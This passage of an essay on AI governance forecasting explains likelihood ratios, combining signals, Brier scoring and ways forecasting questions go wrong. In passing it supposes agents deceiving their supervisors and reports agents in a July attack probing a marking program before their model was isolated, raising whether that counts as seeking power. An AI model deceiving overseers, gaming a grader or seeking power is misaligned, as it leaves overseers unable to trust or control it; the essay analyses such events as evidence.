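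5. *Few actors: will an open-weight model solve Zero Energy?* This is the hardest of the British institute's simulated networks. The model must succeed in at least half of ten or more attempts on the corrected version, according to the institute. If the institute publishes no such test, the question is void. A yes would mean that anyone with enough chips could run a capability that two closed models had in 2026, and would count against the claim that few actors can reach the frontier. A no would suggest that the lag had grown.

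6. *Tolerable cost: do new models add much to medical research?* Researchers without funding from the developer must give a model released in 2027 and one at least a year older the same set of 20 or more unsolved biomedical tasks, with the same tools and budget. A yes requires the newer model to solve at least twice as many. The source is a published paper with the full list of tasks, and without one the question is void. A yes would suggest that a halt costs more than supporters think. A no would suggest that existing models could supply much of the benefit.

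The ratios in the next table are examples for readers to replace with their own. The ratios for the two questions that can be void apply only if somebody publishes a test.

| Question | Yes if the claim is true | Yes if it is false | Ratio for a yes | Ratio for a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2. Detection | 15% | 3% | 5 | 0.88 |
| 3. Reciprocity | 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.88 |
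| 4. Sound body | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.82 |
| 5. Few actors | 35% | 80% | 0.44 | 3.25 |
| 6. Tolerable cost | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that rivals would reciprocate would raise that estimate to 29% after a yes to the third question and lower it to 18% after a no, which is a small change for a year of waiting. A yes to a question about inspectors in Chinese data centres would raise the estimate much more, but there is almost no chance of one before 2028.

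### Combining the answers

If two independent signals each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, and a 30% estimate rises to 79%. If two newspapers report the same signal, the ratio stays at 3 and the estimate rises only to 56%.

Most real cases lie between these two, and handling them means asking how likely the second signal was given the first. Suppose METR reports that agents deceived their supervisors, and a month later the British institute publishes its own account of the episode. If a second account was 90% likely whether or not AI is dangerous enough to justify a limit, its likelihood ratio is 1. The second account might still be useful if she had doubted METR's facts.

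The superforecasters' answers in the extinction study show that multiplying the effects of separate questions can badly overstate their combined effect. Judged separately, the four top questions would have multiplied their risk estimates by about 13, 23, 2.4 and 1.9 on average, a combined factor of more than 1,000. When McCaslin and colleagues asked about all four happening together, the answer was 10.7. A few extreme answers inflated the separate averages, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. But the group's average risk estimate at that point was 0.94%, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives a probability far above 100%.

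One event can legitimately change her view of two claims. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was evidence about both danger and detection. But she should note the attack next to both entries, so that she remembers they came from the same week in July.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One archived question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, about American and Chinese collaboration on AI research, had "less than 15%" among its possible answers. The crowd's final forecast for that answer was 4%, and it did not happen, so on that answer alone the crowd scored:

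(0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

If it had happened, the score would have been 0.96², or about 0.92. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The reader needs a single forecast for each question to score her own list. If she gives detection a 30% chance, the table implies a 6.6% probability of a yes to the second question (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 3%). She should write that number down too, and if it looks absurd, at least one of the three numbers used to calculate it is wrong.

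It is easy to score well on rare events. Someone who gives every proposed AI treaty a 2% chance will have a very good score until a government signs one. It is therefore better to compare forecasters who answered the same questions, as the RAND archive's rankings do. Scores are also little help in judging whether a ratio was right. A yes to the second question can't show whether that answer was five times as likely in a world where detection works as in one where it doesn't, because we can observe only one of those worlds.

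### How a list goes wrong

The wording of a forecasting question can seem clear until something happens that might count. One question in the extinction study is whether an AI that cost more than $5 million will seek power, for example by hacking, so that its developers have to disable or destroy it. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the research model behind most of it. One person could argue that isolation counts as disabling, and another could reply that the agents were trying to understand a marking program, not to gain power. The answer matters because a yes would have multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 2.4 on average.

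Diplomacy often produces understandings that are not formal agreements. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives the example of the understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, and says AI talks are likely to produce more of them. Anyone writing a forecasting question about an "agreement" therefore has to specify whether two matching press statements would count.

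People also change their thresholds after seeing a result. A sceptic who said a trial with 100 chips would impress her may decide that only 10,000 would. She may be right, if she has learned something about large data centres. She should still settle the original question under its original rule and record the change before opening a new question. This is easier to stick to if someone who disagrees with her judges the result.

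Governments and companies can stage some indicators, much as Finke fears they would with treaty conditions. If both governments knew that analysts were watching for use of the hotline, they could arrange a call about a trivial fault. The best protection is to have outsiders do the measuring and to prefer indicators that governments and companies can't produce without giving something up.

A year without a reported incident is harder to interpret, because some incidents may never become public. Suppose a serious deception would occur during the year with 60% probability if AI is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. If every case became public, a year without a reported case would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If only a quarter of cases became public, the ratio would be about 0.89, which is barely worth recording. The American testing center has reportedly stopped publishing research, so a lack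 of bad news from it should reassure readers less.

Some forecasting questions are resolved too late to inform the decisions they bear on. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a collaboration between the security think tank and Metaculus, asks whether the United States or China will have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. The answer will be based on what is public in 2038. The long wait makes it more reliable, but it will come too late for anyone negotiating in 2027.

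The list should include steps that would come before an agreement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* suggests Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's method of writing clusters of short-term questions that show early which future is emerging. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) also ties forecasts of near-term trends to larger scenarios. For an AI agreement, the steps might be an agreed definition of an incident, a named official at each end of a communication line, an exchange of tests and then a joint trial. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the dialogue between Washington and Beijing to take at least one to two years and not to produce a single arms control treaty. The lack of a treaty in December 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of failure, but it would be a bad sign if the two sides had not yet agreed on a definition.

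The list should also give a decision for each indicator and the time needed to carry it out. If monitoring equipment takes two years to build, a government that waits for the answer to the second question before ordering any won't have the equipment until the end of 2029.
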